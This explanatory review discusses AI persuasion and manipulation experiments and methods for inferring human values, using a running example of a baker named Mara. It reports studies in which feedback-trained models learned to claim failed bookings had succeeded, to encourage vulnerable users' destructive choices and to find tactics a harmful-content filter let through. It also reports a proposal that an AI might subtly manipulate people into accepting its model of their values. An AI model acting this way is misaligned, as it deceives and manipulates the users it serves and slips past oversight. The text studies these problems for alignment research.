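The largest experiments on influence by AI are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion, and most then talked for nine minutes on average with a model that tried to change their view. The researchers compared their later ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

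In these experiments, people still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect a month after talking to GPT-4o, so politeness to the chatbot cannot explain the whole effect.

The researchers tried eight strategies. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while one told to use a lot of facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Appealing to people's moral values, or getting them to talk about their own experiences, worked less well than just telling the model to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

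Giving people evidence is the standard example of honest persuasion, but the models that gave the most evidence were also less accurate. When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78 per cent were accurate. Another language model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers.

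Falsehood doesn't seem to have made the claims persuasive. In one version, the researchers told a model to make things up, and its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, after controlling for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that false ones made a model more persuasive. A model that tries to produce 25 factual claims in nine minutes probably makes some false ones because it runs out of good ones.

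It is hard to say whether this counts as manipulation. Under DeepMind's definition, persuasion is rational only if the evidence is trustworthy, and people who hear a new claim every 20 seconds or so can't check whether it is. They may have weighed each claim as well as they could, or the number of claims may have impressed them, and the experiments fit both explanations. Researchers could test this by telling people afterwards exactly which claims were false. If people had been weighing the evidence, those who had heard the most false claims should move furthest back towards their original opinion.

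Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some models information about the person, including their age, politics and reasons for their opinion. This added only about 0.4 points. Armstrong worries that an AI which understands people will be able to exploit their weaknesses, and this result suggests that a few personal details don't help much with political arguments. But these details weren't about anyone's weaknesses, and the newest models in the experiments date from the first half of 2025. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. They also doubt that many people would spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot unless they were paid.

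### Labelling manipulation as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether people can resist manipulation when it is pointed out to them. They built a chat window that labels manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies, explains them and names the hidden aim they may serve. They then had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. People who saw the labels moved 78 per cent less towards that aim than people who didn't, and thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less reliable.

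Most of the influence disappeared when it was disclosed, which gives some support to the view that manipulation has to be hidden. One person who tried an early version described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and the labels explained how.

But everyone in the main experiment was talking to a chatbot with a harmful aim, so distrusting it was always the right response. We don't know what would happen if the labels appeared on honest advice. If the neighbour's warning about the creditors were labelled "appeal to fear", Mara might ignore a warning she needed. Smith and colleagues mention the danger of making people distrust everything. To test for it, they would have to put the same labels on some honest conversations, as an imperfect detector would by mistake. If the labels protect people, they should reduce the manipulative chatbot's influence much more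 than the honest one's.

A similar experiment could help show whether observers can tell manipulation from persuasion in general. Researchers could record what people want before a conversation, then randomly assign them to an adviser with an open aim, one with a hidden aim or one that also uses manipulative tactics. Readers who didn't know which adviser was which would try to sort the conversations, first without the record of what each person wanted and then with it. If the readers did much better with the record, that would favour Armstrong, while little difference would favour the philosophers who define manipulation by its means. None of these experiments included such a comparison.

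### Training on simulated approval

In all of these experiments, researchers told the AI whom to influence and in which direction. The theory of incentives predicts that an AI could learn to manipulate people without anyone asking it to, which is more worrying.

Hackenburg and colleagues partly tested this. They trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion, then had the chatbot send the reply with the highest prediction out of at least 12. With openly available models, this made the chatbot 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had rewarded it for being inaccurate. But the study rewarded the chatbot for changing people's minds, which isn't what most companies want. Companies have more reason to reward a chatbot for pleasing people, because users who click a thumbs-up button provide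 free training data and satisfied users tend to come back.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when approval is the reward. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model to write more as it had in the conversations users liked and less as it had in those they disliked, and they repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

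The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, it had to book a ticket with a tool that didn't work. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, it acted as a therapist to users who badly wanted to do something destructive, such as going back to drugs, and it learned to encourage them.

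Most real people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for that. The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting with only a small share of users who would, and gave them backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while it went on giving the others sensible advice. It could still do this when the backgrounds didn't explicitly describe the users as gullible. Armstrong worried about this kind of personal knowledge, which made much more difference here than the profiles did in the political experiments.

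Standard tests of flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored about the same as before, and the model trained with users of whom 2 per cent were vulnerable showed no difference. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of it.

The researchers also had another language model filter out harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they were sure they still wanted to make the trip. The filter let such questions through because they may be reasonable. In effect, the filter ruled out certain tactics and the model learned one that was still allowed. This would be expected when training selects for whatever works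 best.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This may not be how the model arrived at the advice. But the result means that an AI asked what it is trying to achieve, as Christiano suggested, might give a reassuring answer without deliberately lying.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the users were not real. The researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies, so it is unsurprising that such replies earned approval. The experiment does show that simple training can teach a model to give these replies despite its safety training, and to identify the few users who reward them. It doesn't show how many real people resemble these users. Williams and colleagues argue that the proportion hardly matters, since 2 per cent is enough for a model to learn this behaviour.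 They also cite a study by Wen and others in which real people rated a model's answers, and the model learned to convince them that wrong answers were right.

The simulated users also had no lives outside the conversation. They couldn't look back a week later and regret what they had done, so the researchers and the language model they used as a judge decided on their behalf that the encouragement was bad for them.

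### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* fills part of this gap by analysing 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. It defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values, so the definition depends heavily on the person.

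The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, couldn't apply this definition directly because a transcript rarely shows a person's values. Instead, they had a language model rate each conversation's potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion or someone hands over their moral decisions to it. By this standard, a visit to the doctor also has potential for disempowerment, but whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor does what the patient would consider best. So the study measures how often Claude could have led people astray, and provides much less evidence of how often it did.

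Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might have severely distorted someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

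These rates are rough. The researchers compared the language model's ratings with 350 ratings by one person, and over 95 per cent were within one level. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a model that rated every conversation mild would have been within one level on all but the severe cases.

In most of the flagged conversations, Claude gave people what they asked for. They wanted it to confirm their suspicions, tell them whether a partner was manipulative, or write a message they could send word for word. A friend who is too agreeable and always available would therefore be a better comparison than the buyer.

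The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Across subjects, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Training a chatbot directly on these ratings would therefore reward such conversations, as the theory predicts.

The ratings differed when a transcript contained signs that something had actually gone wrong. Some people sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". They gave far fewer thumbs up than average. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and sometimes acted on it, gave more thumbs up than average. Most of them still held the belief, so, like Bob after his conversion, they no longer objected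 to a change they might otherwise have objected to.

So approval does sometimes fall when people are unhappy with an influence, but only if they notice it before they give the rating. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of the conversations from December, and signs that a user regretted an action appeared in 0.018 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

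None of this shows that training on approval caused the behaviour. People chose which conversations to rate, and we don't know how they would have rated a different reply to the same question. The study's preference model didn't strongly favour disempowering replies, which suggests that Anthropic's training doesn't simply copy what users like. Flagged conversations became more common among the rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models might explain the increase, but so might people becoming more willing to confide in Claude, or a change in who gave ratings.

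The study also has no record of what anyone wanted before they started talking to Claude. If someone asks Claude to write a message to an estranged brother, the transcript could be the same whether they are giving up a decision that should be theirs or decided long ago to get back in touch and want help with the wording.

A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same model on ratings from real people. One copy would learn from ratings people gave immediately, and the other from ratings they gave a month later, after learning how things had turned out. New volunteers would write down what they wanted and what kinds of influence they would accept, then use one of the copies without knowing which. If training on immediate approval is the problem, the first copy should cause more of the changes people had ruled out in advance.

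Williams and colleagues thought repeatedly retraining a model on real people's ratings would be very expensive, and perhaps unethical in settings like therapy. It would be safer to start with travel bookings or shopping. The researchers would also need to keep what the volunteers wrote at the beginning, because anyone whose standards changed during the month might give the model a thumbs up both times.

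## What an AI can learn about values from human behaviour

An AI that works for Mara will rarely have a record of what she wanted before anyone influenced her, so it has to infer this from evidence such as her signature. How much the AI can learn from a signature depends on what it assumes about people who sign things, as a short calculation shows.

### One signature

Suppose the AI starts with even odds that Mara wants the contract for its own sake, apart from any threat. It assumes that people sign what they want 90 per cent of the time and what they don't want 10 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

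P(wants it | signed) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose the AI knows that the buyer has threatened Mara's brother. It assumes that threatened people sign 95 per cent of the time if they want the contract and 90 per cent of the time if they don't. The same formula gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent. The AI learns almost nothing from the signature, because nearly everyone in her position would sign.

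| What the AI assumes | Signs if she wants it | Signs if she doesn't | Chance she wants it, once she has signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has interfered with her | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| A threat makes nearly everyone sign | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| A sleepless night wears down resistance | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| A sleepless night stops people hiding what they want | 98% | 2% | 98% |

The AI can't find the right rates by watching more people. Suppose it sees thousands of threatened people and 92.5 per cent of them sign. If half of them wanted the contract, this fits signing rates of 95 per cent for those who wanted it and 90 per cent for those who didn't. It fits rates of 100 and 85 equally well, and also 85 and 100, in which case a signature is weak evidence that the person doesn't want the contract. Researchers could ask people what they want before threatening them, but they would then be assuming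 that the answers are true. The rates are a normative assumption that the AI has to get from somewhere other than the signatures.

### Random mistakes

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and sometimes choose a worse one at random. In the standard version, the probability of a choice c is proportional to

exp(β · U(c))

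where U(c) is the expected value of the choice to the person and β measures how reliably they choose. If β is 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. If β is 1 and the contract is worth 2.2 points more to Mara than refusing, she signs 90 per cent of the time.

This handles the threat quite well. Suppose the contract is worth either 2.2 points or -2.2 points to Mara, and the danger to her brother makes refusing 4.4 points worse for her. She would then sign 90 per cent of the time if the contract were bad for her and almost always if it were good, so her signature raises the AI's estimate of the probability that the contract is good for her to only 53 per cent. The AI needs to know about the threat and how much she cares about her brother, but it needs no special theory of how people think under threat.

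Noisy rationality does much worse with mistakes that people repeat. If Mara signs three similar contracts on three sleepless nights, an AI that uses the 90 and 10 per cent rates treats each signature as separate evidence and becomes 99.9 per cent sure that she wants them. If it lowered β to 0.1 for tired people, one signature would raise its estimate only to 55 per cent. But as long as β is above 0, signing is always some evidence that she wants the contract, so the AI can never conclude that exhaustion made her do the opposite of what she wanted.

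Lowering β for a whole situation also throws away good evidence. If Mara refuses after a sleepless night, her refusal is strong evidence of what she wants, but the AI would discount it as heavily as a signature. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier methods for training AI on people's ratings, and adjusts β for each response instead. To adjust β this way for Mara, the AI would already have to know that exhaustion pushes people towards signing.

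### Known biases

Psychologists have described many systematic mistakes that people make, and an AI can allow for those it knows about. Most people offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days choose the $110. If they can choose again when the 30 days are up, some of them take the $100. An AI that knows people overvalue immediate rewards can infer that such a person still cares about the extra $10.

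A known bias can even make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person near a dangerous hole could go for either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

An AI that assumes the wrong bias can draw the wrong conclusion about what a person values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. But an AI that knows only about people's bias towards immediate rewards might decide that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can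 enjoy writing it again.

An AI needs to model people's false beliefs separately from their wants. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a method by Gong and Zhang that infers both what people want and what they wrongly believe about the effects of their actions. The AI needs to infer both when the buyer lies about the cancellation clause. But either a false belief or an unusual want can explain the same signature, so the method still needs assumptions about which is more likely.

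Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that any list of biases will leave some out. They would replace the list with one principle, resource rationality, which says that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. Under this principle, Mara is very unlikely to consistently do the opposite of what she wants, because that would be a poor use of her brainpower. The principle also gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. That is usually sensible, but Mara may have thought longest about her decision on the night when the buyer wouldn't let her sleep, and that decision would then get the most weight.

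### Learned biases

An AI could instead learn people's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people who moved around a grid looking for squares with high rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also made random mistakes. A neural network learned how these people planned, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the people did.

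Any behaviour is consistent with any set of wants, so the network couldn't work out what a person wanted from behaviour alone. The researchers therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the network the person's wants for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. In the other, they gave it no information about wants, but first trained it to plan rationally and then let it adjust from there.

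Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the available reward that acting on its conclusions would earn. The version with known wants scored 90 per cent on average and the version with a rational start 86 per cent. The same kind of network scored 80 per cent when it assumed noisy rationality and 67 per cent when it assumed perfect rationality. So learning the biases helped, but the network planned imperfectly. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, exact calculation scored 98 per cent and the learned planners about 87. Shah and colleagues thought this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though better networks would reduce it.

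They also tried leaving out both kinds of help. The network then scored about 3 per cent, so it had learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Yet it predicted their behaviour better than before. For the perfectly rational person, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of moves on new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the version with a rational start. Someone choosing between the two versions by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have picked the one that had learned less about what people wanted.

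In Mara's case, the doubtful assumption is that people plan the same way in similar tasks. Signing a contract looks like the same task whether or not she has slept, but the sleepless night matters because it may have changed how she plans. Ordinary experience causes a milder version of this problem. Someone who runs a bakery presumably gets better at it, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods for learning people's errors assume that their policy stays fixed.

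### Making things go wrong on purpose

An AI could also experiment on people. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a person who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, while an AI sees the choices but not the results. Suppose Mara remembers every good delivery of flour correctly but remembers half of the bad ones as good. Suppliers who are reliable 60 per cent of the time then seem reliable 80 per cent of it. She orders just like an unbiased baker whose suppliers really are that reliable, and Biechy and colleagues prove that no analysis of the orders alone can tell the two bakers apart.

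They also prove that an AI can detect confirmation bias, in which people dismiss bad news more readily the more confident they already are. The AI makes an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person soon abandons it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to tell the two apart fairly reliably. A gentler version, which let people choose freely, took 27 rounds and put unbiased people through about 10 failures.

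An AI using this test to find out whether Mara was fooling herself about a supplier would have to spoil more than a dozen deliveries. By most definitions that would be manipulation. Biechy and colleagues say that so many failures would be far too disruptive in real life, and that AI systems should never fabricate outcomes. The AI could also mistake loyalty for bias, and the test can completely miss the bias of a person who notices every failure but overlooks some successes.

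### What people say about themselves and each other

Asking Mara would be simpler. Suppose that the morning after the threat she tells her AI that she never wanted to sign. If people who didn't want a contract say this 80 per cent of the time, and people who did want it say so 20 per cent of the time, the AI's estimate of the probability that she wanted the contract falls from 51 to 21 per cent, so it learns much more from her remark than it did from her signature.

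But 80 and 20 are assumed rates too. If the buyer's threat still stands, the seller may say she is delighted with the sale whether or not she is. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are only partly aware of their own biases. So the AI can't simply rely on her own judgment of how rational she was.

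Her sister and friends can help with this, because people often agree about when someone isn't thinking clearly. An AI can also learn these shared judgements from text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models learn roughly what people mean by words such as "helpful" and "honest" by imitating how people use them. A language model has presumably been trained on thousands of stories in which someone signs something under threat, so a programmer would not need to tell it that the signature means little.

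This is probably the most practical source of normative assumptions. It works best where people agree and have plenty of experience. Charlie Steiner doubts it will work in unfamiliar cases. Two people may agree that they want to be healthy while meaning slightly different things. With today's medicine the difference hardly matters, but if it became possible to replace most of the body with machinery, one of them might gladly accept and the other might be horrified. A commenter replied that the AI could look for cases where the possible meanings lead to different choices and ask people about those. Steiner didn't trust people to give considered answers to such strange questions.

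### Alice's program

Another source of evidence is how a person reaches a decision. For Alice, the poker player who wants either to win Bob's money or to flatter him by losing, Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs that she might be following:

- Estimate the chance of winning from the cards. If it is above one half, stay in.
- Estimate the chance of winning from how Bob is behaving. If it is below one half, stay in.

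Both programs keep her in the game, but anyone who can read the program can tell which motive she has.

That is true only if the labels in the program are right. Suppose the number labelled "chance of winning" in the second program is really the chance of losing. The same program then describes a woman who thinks Bob is bluffing and wants his money. Researchers studying a brain would have to supply the labels themselves.

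Armstrong suggests doing this by prediction. If a pattern in Alice's brain rises and falls with the strength of her cards, it probably represents her cards. Armstrong warns that a researcher who can choose among enough complicated patterns will find some that fit by luck. The method also seems better suited to beliefs than to wants, because we can check Alice's beliefs about her cards against the cards themselves, but have nothing similar to compare with her wish to win.

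### Armstrong's construction

Armstrong has proposed a research agenda that starts from what goes on in people's heads and aims to build a utility function for one person at one time. A utility function here is a reward function that scores whole histories of the world. Armstrong would build it from partial preferences, which are simple comparisons people make in their mental pictures of the world, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor, or not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. Nothing in nature makes these comparisons a person's real preferences, and Armstrong acknowledges that treating them that way is a normative assumption.

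People have only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the AI considers how they would answer short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long story could change what the person wants. The AI gives more weight to preferences the person holds strongly and less to those about very unusual situations. It then extends the preferences to cover more cases and adds them up. Meta-preferences can raise or lower the weights.

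Suppose Mara's wish to keep the bakery has a weight of 6 and her wish for free evenings has a weight of 4. The AI concludes that she should keep the bakery. Then she says she would like to be less sentimental about business, which halves the first weight to 3, and the AI concludes that she should sell. If she also says she wants to be someone who sticks with things, and this raises that weight by half to 4.5, the AI concludes again that she should keep the bakery. The result can depend on which questions the AI happened to ask.

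Armstrong accepts that there are many ways to combine a person's preferences, and hopes that all the reasonable ones avoid disaster. If Mara strongly prefers that nobody dies, that preference should outweigh any odd result from combining her others. This hope seems reasonable for extreme outcomes, but it doesn't settle whether she should sell.

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner likes the general approach but thinks the brief descriptions of its steps leave out most of the work. He points out that the AI has to recover both each comparison and the mental picture behind it. He is also wary of letting meta-preferences control the process, because people often recommend principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if anyone applied them.

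Steiner argues that once we have chosen a model of Mara and a procedure for extracting her values from it, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. The best it can do is model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agrees, which is why the agenda describes constructing a utility function rather than discovering one.

In the calculation about Mara's signature, the AI's 51 per cent estimate that she wants the contract may therefore be about what a certain procedure would conclude if someone carried it out in full, rather than about a fact already settled in her head. If two sensible procedures give opposite answers, more data won't show which is right, and the buyer will have harmed her according to one and helped her according to the other.

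People may also reject the result. Armstrong expects that if an AI tells someone what they really prefer, they will almost inevitably say no, partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. One remedy is to involve people in building the function. Armstrong also suggests that if we were confident the function was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the function instead. Letting them change it seems better, because our confidence in the function would rest on the same assumptions they were disputing.

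### A good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong foundation. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes those values don't determine a preference. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, so either one option ranks higher or the two are equal.

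Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI follow the standards of its role, which the people affected should agree on. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, helps them make hard choices without deciding for them, and refuses to harm others. They argue that developers already do something like this. When companies pay people to compare a chatbot's answers, they usually ask which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one the rater would personally enjoy.

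This approach works well in Mara's case. A conscientious notary won't witness her signature if she is drugged, hasn't slept or is afraid of the buyer, and will tell her that the contract has no cancellation clause. The notary doesn't need to know whether she secretly wants to sell, because Mara can come back next week if she does.

An assistant has to know more than a notary, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it must still learn each user's preferences and estimate their goals to judge whether an action is helpful. They also want it to let people's values grow in acceptable ways without manipulating them, so it needs some way to tell acceptable growth from manipulation. Role-based standards reduce how much the AI must infer about Mara, but it still has to recognise when she isn't in a fit state to decide.

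An AI that follows instructions could also have a reason to influence which instructions it gets. If it scores well on easy tasks, it may persuade people to give it easy ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving it preferences only between outcomes of the same instructions. It would then try to do each task well, but would not prefer one task to another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

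### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would let an AI influence what people want, within limits. They compare a person's expected preferences at each time t with what they would have been under some baseline, and call the distance between the two Δ(t). The AI must satisfy

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

where δ is a limit for any one time and B is a budget for the whole period. The baseline needn't be inaction. For a teaching program, it could be what a human tutor would have done.

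δ is meant to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they are from the baseline. Suppose Mara's attachment to the bakery would have stayed at 60 out of 100, and δ is 5. The AI could move it to 55 on the first day and keep it there. The budget also counts a change again every day it lasts, so this 5-point shift would use up 1,825 points in a year, even if it came from an honest conversation that Mara was glad of. And because the formula compares averages, an AI equally likely to make her love the bakery or hate it could score zero. Designers could fix much of this by limiting the change from one day to the next and comparing the whole range of likely outcomes.

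Kanwal and Tran add other constraints, including one against making people's factual errors worse, which would rule out the buyer's lie. They accept that a baseline of inaction is a poor guide when someone is already addicted or suffering discrimination. They also accept that their framework does not specify which changes count as improvements.

The limits also apply to a person's preferences, which Kanwal and Tran treat as hidden, so the AI has to estimate them from behaviour, feedback and language. If it applies the ordinary 90 and 10 per cent rates to Mara's signature, it will record a large change in what she wants, even though the buyer has only frightened her.
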